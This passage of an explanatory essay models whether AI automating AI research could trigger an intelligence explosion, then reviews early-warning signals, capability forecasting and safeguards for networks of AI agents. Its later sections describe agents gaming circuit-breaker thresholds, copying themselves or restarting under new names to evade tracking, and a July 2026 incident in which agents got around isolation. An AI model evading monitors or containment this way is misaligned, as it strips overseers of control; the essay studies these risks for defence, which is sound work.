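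While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, a doubling of A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. L then grows in step with A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to

A^(λ − β).

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the returns parameter r = λ/β is above 1. This parameter is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The table assumes β = 1 and a first doubling that takes six months.

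| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 87% | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 100% | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 123% | 39 months | 15 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. At r = 1.2, all the doublings after the tenth would take less than a year in total, however many there were. The equation therefore predicts infinite efficiency within four years, which is impossible, so it must stop being accurate before then.

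A loop with r below 1 can still bring large gains, because automation speeds up research at the start. Suppose progress becomes ten times as fast on the day AI takes over the research, and r is 0.7. The pace then falls with every doubling of software efficiency and returns to its old level after about 11 doublings. By then, less than two years have passed and software is about 2,000 times as efficient, which people might well call an explosion even though progress was slowing throughout.

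### How large is r?

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that r is probably above 1. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They take their figures from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared progress in three areas of AI research with the number of people publishing in each. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9.

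With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of training efficiency takes 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues start from today's pace of one doubling about every 4.5 months, so progress would be ten times as fast after roughly a year and a half.

Naam criticises this model for assuming such a high λ, and he is right that it does. Ord's estimate for swarms is far lower, at 0.5 to 0.7. If we replace 1.40 with 0.6 and keep β the same, r drops to 0.59 and each doubling takes a third longer than the last.

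But that substitution is not quite fair, because the same historical record determines both λ and β. When software improves at a steady rate, the gains from adding researchers must exactly offset the growing difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if both triple every year, r is 1 whatever λ is. With λ at 0.6, the record behind Chan and colleagues' estimates would imply a β of about 0.43 and leave r at 1.39.

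A low λ would therefore slow the runaway without preventing it. Each doubling would take 89% as long as the last, and a tenfold increase in pace would take about three years and 20 doublings, instead of the 17 months and 8.5 doublings in the original calculation. Naam's objection would be decisive if AI agents were much worse at dividing up work than the people in the historical record. Ord's comparison with human teams suggests that they aren't, though very large numbers of copies of one model may think too much alike for that to hold.

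A λ of 1.40 is still suspicious. It implies that researchers in AI as a whole make one another more productive, when researchers usually get in one another's way. Rising computing power probably produced some of the progress that was attributed to researchers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the true r lower. They also list reasons why r could be higher, such as improvements made after a model's main training, which most estimates leave out.

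The 90% intervals for r are wide. In two of the three research areas they include values well below 1, and one of these runs from 0.38 to 2.7. The estimates also measure how efficiently companies train models, while the number of AI systems doing research depends on how efficiently models run. Nobody knows whether r is the same for both.

### What the equation leaves out

Research also needs computing power for experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Computing power is less of an obstacle if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Some results from very small models carry over to large ones, but success in a small model may be weak evidence that a method will help a company's next frontier model.

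The supply of training data is another possible limit. Internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly got around this limit by letting models learn from their own attempts, which a computer can check. The same method suits AI research because agents can test a change and measure the result. It suits biology less because experiments on cells have to wait for the cells to grow or respond.

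*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how such limits could produce a spurt that soon ends. Suppose training a model has two steps that each account for half the cost, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total cost by 45%, and making it a million times as efficient cuts the total by just under 50%. Progress on that step might accelerate for months without the whole process ever becoming more than twice as efficient.

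The same paper distinguishes the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Agents might become very good at optimising code with a measurable score but improve much more slowly at running a business. The loop could then accelerate inside AI companies and have a far smaller effect outside them. A narrow system might also discover a more general way of learning, which would close the gap.

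### How strong is the loop now?

The estimates of r describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do much of the work. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up without any growth in staff or computing power from outside.

The paper measures capability with Epoch AI's index. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, that gain must increase the company's research effort enough to double efficiency again. If efficiency and research effort have historically grown at the same rate, as the paper assumes, research effort has to double too. That means roughly 15% more research effort for each point.

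The actual figure seems to be about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. At that time, researchers could not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive, which is a compound gain of about 9% for each of the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not currently strong enough but appears to be strengthening.

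By their numbers, each doubling of software efficiency currently produces about 0.56 of the next one, so k, in chain-reaction terms, is 0.56. Doubling a company's staff and computing power would then eventually produce 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, doublings of efficiency, compared with one without the loop. On this estimate, AI already amplifies human effort, but the effect would fade if people stopped adding to that effort.

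Small changes in the inputs can change this result substantially. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples each year, but they cite one estimate that it increases tenfold. If only that figure changed, k would be 1.2, and the loop would already sustain itself. The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain came over the last eight of the 16 points, recent models have added 19% per point, which is above the threshold.

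The fourfold gain is the least reliable number, however, and is probably off in the other direction. It comes from employees' impressions of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Research also speeds up by less than engineers do, because it needs more than labour.

Naam estimates that the loop has roughly a fifth to a tenth of the strength it needs, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures leave it short by a factor of less than two. In the paper's formula, the shortfall would be as large as Naam's if the true gain over those 16 points were 1.3 to 1.6 times. The disagreement may therefore be largely about how much of the benefit that staff report is real, which a company could test by giving some teams a newer model than others.

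### What the companies report

According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Anthropic says Claude "leads" this work, and it used its own models to rate the work.

If AI does 26% of the work and people do the other 74% at their old pace, the company gets through only 100/74, or 1.35, times as much work as before. A share of 50% would double the pace, 90% would make it ten times as fast and 99% a hundred times. If the share rose steadily, research would show little acceleration for a long time and then a great deal, with no critical point on the curve. The last tasks left to people therefore matter most. If AI can never do a tenth of the work, and people get no faster at that tenth, research can never go more than ten times as fast.

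Other figures measure activity. AI systems wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, compared with a few per cent in January 2025. At OpenAI, the share of research computing power used to run coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. Results have grown much less than activity where anyone has compared the two. Naam notes that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. The experiments may have become larger or better chosen, so the 1.6-fold figure could understate the benefit, but hardly by enough to close the gap.

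There is also some evidence on judgement. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. However, OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers complete within hours or days.

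If AI were already accelerating AI research strongly, we would expect models to be improving noticeably faster. But Epoch AI's index has risen only slightly faster since August 2025 than before. According to Naam, Anthropic says that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace. That would be consistent with improvements getting harder to find and AI's help mostly offsetting the added difficulty.

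Company leaders describe the situation more dramatically. Axios quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity". According to the same article, people still select the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

Forecasts vary just as much. In an August 2025 METR study, experts gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029, while people with a strong forecasting record gave 8%. The reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) includes a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". For that to happen, the loop would have to become considerably stronger within about a year than it is in Cunningham and colleagues' central estimate.

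### Slower loops through chips and factories

AI can improve AI through hardware as well as software. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill describe two hardware feedback loops. AI could design better chips, and AI-controlled robots could build more chip factories. The table shows their estimates, which they call very rough.

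| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it would accelerate by itself | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model (about three months) | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Fitting new designs into factories and making the chips (many months) | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Building new factories (years) | 80% | A hundred-thousandfold |

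Forethought's estimates exclude human obstacles such as regulation or war. The chances increase down the table because the evidence on returns is better for hardware. Doubling all the inputs to chip research has historically led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. When the number of robots building robots doubles, their output doubles without any new ideas. Forethought puts the chance of eventual acceleration at 90% if all three loops are running.

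The strongest loop is also the slowest, and for the first decade its slowness can matter more than its strength. A loop that doubles its output every three years grows tenfold in ten years. One that adds 20% every three months would grow about 1,500-fold in the same time, if it could sustain that rate. Davidson and colleagues therefore find it plausible that a software explosion would come first, stall after a thousandfold gain, and give way to slower growth through chips and factories.

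Money links these loops even before robots do. A company with a better model earns more, buys more chips and trains an even better model. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop could in principle sustain acceleration without any contribution from AI researchers. The loop already operates to some extent, although investors still fund most of AI companies' spending.

Delays also limit how far any loop can speed up. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord discusses a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of computers and so work twice as fast on the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and computers become infinitely fast after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, the doublings stop getting shorter at the fourth. From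 then on, speed grows 16-fold a year, which is extraordinarily fast but only exponential.

Ord expects something like this if AI does take over the research: acceleration as rounds get shorter, then fast but steady growth, then a plateau. He considers a full explosion credible but unlikely, partly because research also depends on rare new ideas that current systems have not shown they can produce. He does not find this very reassuring, because a constant tenfold speed-up, with no acceleration after the first step, would already produce a decade of progress each year.

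### Runaway growth and phase transitions

None of these models contains a critical number of modules. The growth rate is a smooth function of A, and a loop with r = 1.2 keeps accelerating without any jump in connectivity or capability. r = 1 is a critical point of a sort, because it separates growth that speeds up from growth that slows down, but nothing abrupt happens when a loop crosses it. With β = 1, progress after ten doublings is about 7% slower than at the start if r = 0.99, and about 7% faster if r = 1.01.

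A phase transition could also happen without a runaway. In the earlier example, a better orchestrator raised a network's completion rate on ten-step tasks from 11% to 90%. If those tasks were AI research, the network would suddenly produce about eight times as many results. With r at 0.7, each doubling of software efficiency after that would still take longer than the one before.

Adding modules affects this loop mainly through L. If a company runs ten times as many agents and λ is 0.6, research becomes four times as fast, but r doesn't change. To get another fourfold speedup, the company would have to multiply its agents by ten again. This growth sustains itself only if better software lets the company afford the extra agents, an effect already included in the equation.

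Better cooperation between the same agents could do more. Suppose β is 0.7 and a new way of organising agents raises λ from 0.6 to 0.8. Then r rises from 0.86 to 1.14, and a loop that was fading begins to accelerate, even though the company has added no modules.

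## Could an approaching transition be recognised in time?

Counting modules may give no warning of a transition, because a network could pass a critical value when its modules cooperate better, even if none are added. Ecologists and climate scientists face a similar problem. They can rarely calculate when a lake or the climate will tip into a new state, so they look for signs that come before many kinds of transition.

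### Critical slowing down

Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, describe the best-known sign. Near some critical points, a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. Let y be the system's distance from its normal state. Then

y at the next step = a × y now + a new random shock,

where a is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step. If the shocks have a variance of σ², the variance of y is σ²/(1 − a²), and the correlation between one reading and the next is a. Both rise as a approaches 1.

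| a | Steps until half a disturbance is gone | Variance of y (in units of σ²) | Readings needed to measure the variance to within about 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 | 330 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 | 1,900 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 | 19,900 |

A subcritical chain reaction follows the same rule, with k in place of a. Each time Fermi's team pulled out the control rod, k rose and the neutron count took longer to level off. In a simulated animal population, Scheffer and colleagues raised the maximum harvest rate from 1 to 2.6, towards the point of collapse. As they did so, the correlation between readings rose from 0.76 to 0.90, and the standard deviation grew almost sixfold.

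A company could test whether a network of agents is recovering more slowly from disturbances by planting a harmless habit in a few of them and timing how long it lasts. If the habit disappears within an hour in March but takes a day in June, the network may be getting closer to a critical point. Scheffer and colleagues note that such a test can use disturbances too small to set off the transition.

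The method has worked in at least one field experiment. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison (*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, 2011). Warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

### Why the signs may not appear

Slowing down shows up in a system's response to small disturbances, but some transitions happen only after a large one. In the earlier model of group influence, for example, a habit can take hold only if enough of the population start with it together. If 1% start with it, adopters rarely meet in groups, so the habit fades almost as fast as it would without group influence, and its quick disappearance gives no sign of the threshold.

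In other systems, variance falls before a transition. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes a model in which the variance of a prey population falls as predation approaches the level that wipes it out. It also describes systems that recover more slowly from disturbances without any abrupt shift following. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Gelbaum, 2019) shows how correlation can fall along with variance. An observer therefore has to know what kind of transition to expect before interpreting a change in variance, and nobody knows this for networks of AI agents.

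A sudden change from outside gives no such warning. A better orchestrator, the most plausible cause of a sudden patchwork AGI, would be a change of this kind. A company can release one in an afternoon, and the network might show no unusual behaviour the day before.

Even where the signs exist, they are hard to distinguish from chance fluctuations. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) tested an alarm based on variance on simulated data. When they set it to catch 90% of transitions, it also went off in 49% of the cases with no transition. If one in ten monitored periods preceded a transition, only about 17% of the alarms would be correct.

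Field results are mixed at best. Scheffer and colleagues had cited rising variance in brain activity before epileptic seizures as an example of an early warning, but *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019) disputes this. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) studied temperature records from ten beehives, five of which later collapsed after a mite infestation. They tested whether the trend in variance could distinguish a hive that collapsed from one that survived. It did so 32% of the time with daily readings and 53% with readings every 20 minutes, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. A falling average temperature did better, at 57% and 66%, though ten hives are too few for firm conclusions.

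### When the system changes faster than the baseline

In Proverbio and colleagues' simulations of a bee colony, signs of an approaching transition became statistically detectable only after about 1,600 days. AI systems change much faster. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) describes experiments in which heat sets off sound oscillations. The faster the experimenters changed the conditions, the less warning they got.

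Suppose any disturbance in a firm's network of agents shrinks by a tenth each hour, so a = 0.9. According to the table, measuring the variance takes about 1,900 hourly readings, or 11 weeks. Detecting a rise takes at least two such periods, and by then the firm may have replaced the model its agents run on. A new model can change both a and the size of the shocks, which makes the old readings useless as a baseline. At a = 0.99, a single measurement takes more than two years.

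Agents that react within minutes are easier to monitor, because the same measurements would take 32 hours at a = 0.9 and two weeks at a = 0.99. More frequent readings help only if the agents react that quickly, since readings taken a second apart usually contain almost the same information. Even two weeks may be too long, as the collaboration among OpenAI's agents in July 2026 lasted less than a week.

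### Predicting abilities before they appear

Researchers can try to predict a particular ability instead of watching for general signs. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, did this for tasks on which small models score no better than chance. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on examples of one task, lets a weaker model succeed at that task. The more examples the model gets, the weaker it can be and still succeed. Snell and colleagues measured this shift in models with 3 billion parameters, then extended the curve back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt to estimate the loss at which models should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

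They checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats (the usual unit of loss) of the true value. Even a small error in loss can mean a large error in the required model size. For Meta's LLaMA 2, they calculated that lowering the loss by 0.15 nats would require increasing the model from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats would misjudge the required size by a factor of two to three, though many of their errors were much smaller.

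On general exam questions, the method worked up to 4.3 times the training compute in advance. The limit was 3.9 times on mathematical word problems and only about twice on the other two tasks. If a developer uses four times as much compute for each new model, the method would at best give warning one model ahead. Snell and colleagues also predicted when LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve a set of hard programming problems, but they had no larger model to test the prediction on.

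Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when a single small model would learn, during training, to continue a sequence that had occurred earlier in the text. This ability depends on a simpler mechanism that looks back at the previous token, so Howe used that mechanism's appearance as the alarm. In 30 training runs, the alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability, about 15% of the time the ability took to appear. A rule based on the model's loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, so it mostly detected the ability as it arrived.

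Howe then tried to break the method with an artificial language in which looking back at the previous token is useful for other reasons. The alarm went off in all ten runs where the ability could not develop. These false alarms disappeared when Howe also required an early change in the model's behaviour. In a separate set of experiments, monitors tuned to avoid false alarms under one training recipe lost their warning time when Howe changed the recipe. This is a preprint by one author on very small models, but few studies of early warning test their alarms on cases where no transition should occur.

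Chance also limits how well a model's size can predict its capabilities. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes models of the same size that either solve a task reliably or fail completely, depending on their random starting parameters. Larger models succeed more often, so a forecast based on size can give only a probability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that later training can make models with similar compute perform very differently.

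Snell and colleagues suspect that their method would work less well for agents that must combine many skills. It would also be difficult to apply to a network, which has no single model to fine-tune. Howe's approach could work for networks, but only if researchers first found something that reliably forms in a network before a collective ability appears.

### What tests of single agents miss

A company can test every agent it sells without learning what they can do together. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, a rare norm spread widely when agents met in pairs but almost died out in groups of three. The agents also played a game in which they could contribute to a common pot, and more than 89% cooperated whether they met in pairs or in groups. Testing their willingness to cooperate would not have revealed the difference in how the norm spread.

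Testing every combination isn't practical either. A hundred agents can form 161,700 different teams of three and about 75 million teams of five. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the teams that agents actually form. They suggest three signals of an emerging patchwork AGI:

- **Tasks that only coalitions can solve.** A network routinely completes tasks that none of its members can complete alone, across many fields.
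- **New productive collaborations.** Agents that had not worked together before begin to do things neither could do, and this happens more and more often.
- **Stable, dense clusters.** Some agents exchange so much information for so long that they act as a persistent "intelligence core".

Tasks that only a coalition of agents can solve are the most direct evidence of collective ability, provided that a single agent gets as much computing power as the coalition. But this evidence can weaken while the network gets stronger, because a better model may learn to do alone what used to take a coalition.

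The rate of new collaborations comes closest to measuring k for improvements. But if the number of agents and the rate of new collaborations both double, each agent is no more productive than before. Monitors would therefore have to count new collaborations per agent or per attempt, and decide which results are different enough to count as new.

Clusters of agents are the easiest signal to compute but also the easiest to misread, because routine work produces them too. Three bookkeeping agents that exchange invoices all day form a stable, dense cluster, and so do the agents in any well-run automated firm. Tomašev and colleagues would look for clusters alongside sudden gains in problem-solving and growing control of resources. They also expect the members to be hard to track, because agents can copy themselves, create helpers, or disappear and restart under another name.

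Detecting any of the three signals requires access to the agents' messages and results. One company can monitor its own agents, but a patchwork might run across hundreds of companies that have no reason to share their records. Tomašev and colleagues add that if patchwork AGI emerges gradually, monitors may have to follow trends as well as watch for thresholds.

### Safeguards that do not need a forecast

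Tomašev and colleagues propose placing agents in a controlled market, separate from the open internet, with a gate on every channel to the outside. Circuit breakers would slow or stop activity if agents suddenly began trading far more often, seizing resources or making new tools at an unusual rate. The response could range from higher charges for a few agents to pausing all non-essential activity. Capability caps would quarantine agents that create too many new agents or whose test scores jump. In an emergency, operators could switch off the tools that agents use to modify themselves.

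Some of the triggers would stay secret, because agents that know the breaker trips at 1,000 messages an hour may learn to send 999.

Circuit breakers are more promising against cascades than critical slowing down, which has to be measured in advance. A breaker only needs to react faster than the cascade grows. Suppose traffic between agents starts to double every hour, and the breaker trips at ten times the normal level. It trips after about 3 hours and 20 minutes if it checks continuously, whereas traffic could in principle grow 16-million-fold between a person's daily checks.

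Traffic monitoring is much less effective at detecting a jump in ability, because a new orchestrator could make a network far more capable before its traffic changes. Companies could reduce this risk by first testing each new orchestrator on a small, isolated part of the network, though that part might lack the skills that make the whole network dangerous.

Parts of the proposal are already in use, such as limits on how often a program may call an online service. Tomašev and colleagues write that early work on controlling agents as they run has begun to explore circuit breakers, but that many of their proposed measures are not yet fully developed. In the July 2026 incident, agents got around one of these measures, isolation. The incident did not test the proposed market as a whole, which relies on several layers of defence because any one may fail.

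### An experiment that could find a transition

To find out whether connecting agents produces a phase transition in problem-solving, researchers would have to hold total computing power constant and separately vary the number of agents, the number of others whose work each agent reads, and the diversity of their models and tools. Developers usually change several of these at once, so they cannot tell which one caused an improvement.

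Suppose every group gets 1,000 agent-hours to work on the same set of hard problems. In a group of ten, each agent gets 100 hours, while in a group of 1,000 each gets one hour. The larger group may do worse because no agent has enough time to finish anything. Each group therefore needs a control group of the same agents, with the same budgets but no links between them. The difference between the linked and unlinked scores measures what connection adds at that size.

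The researchers would plot this gain against the number of links per agent, once for each group size. A steep rise at one size would prove little, because any finite group can produce a steep curve without a phase transition. So they would need to check whether the rise gets sharper as the groups get larger, which physicists call a finite-size test.

As links are added to a random network, the largest cluster's share of the nodes starts to climb near an average of one link per node, gradually in a small network and sharply in a large one. With one link per node, the largest cluster contains roughly a fifth of the nodes in a network of 100 but only about 1% in a network of a million. With 1.5 links per node, it contains more than half in both. This is why activity rose smoothly in Shrager, Hogg and Huberman's small networks.

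An ordinary steep curve doesn't sharpen in this way. The share of ten-function tasks a system can do rises steeply with the reliability of each function, but the curve is the same for 100 agents as for a million. A discontinuous transition would show a third pattern, in which the rise itself would get steeper with every increase in size, and repeated runs near the critical point would split into two groups, one with large gains and one with almost none.

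Researchers could also add links and then remove them while the agents keep their memories. If a gain appears at 20 links per agent but lasts until only 10 remain, the network has two stable states anywhere between those two numbers, as the model of group influence predicts for habits.

It is unclear whether anyone has run the full test on problem-solving. Lu and colleagues varied how language-model agents were grouped and ran groups of 8 to 100, but they measured the spread of a norm and how evenly agents took part, not whether the groups solved harder problems. Anthropic's comparison of up to 100 Claude agents measured performance, but Understanding AI's account mentions only changes in group size and time.

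Such an experiment could be feasible for a large developer. Testing three group sizes, five levels of connection (including none) and three levels of diversity, with 20 repetitions of each combination, would take 900 runs. At 1,000 agent-hours each, the runs would take 900,000 agent-hours, about as many as OpenAI's agents spent on the Navier–Stokes problem.
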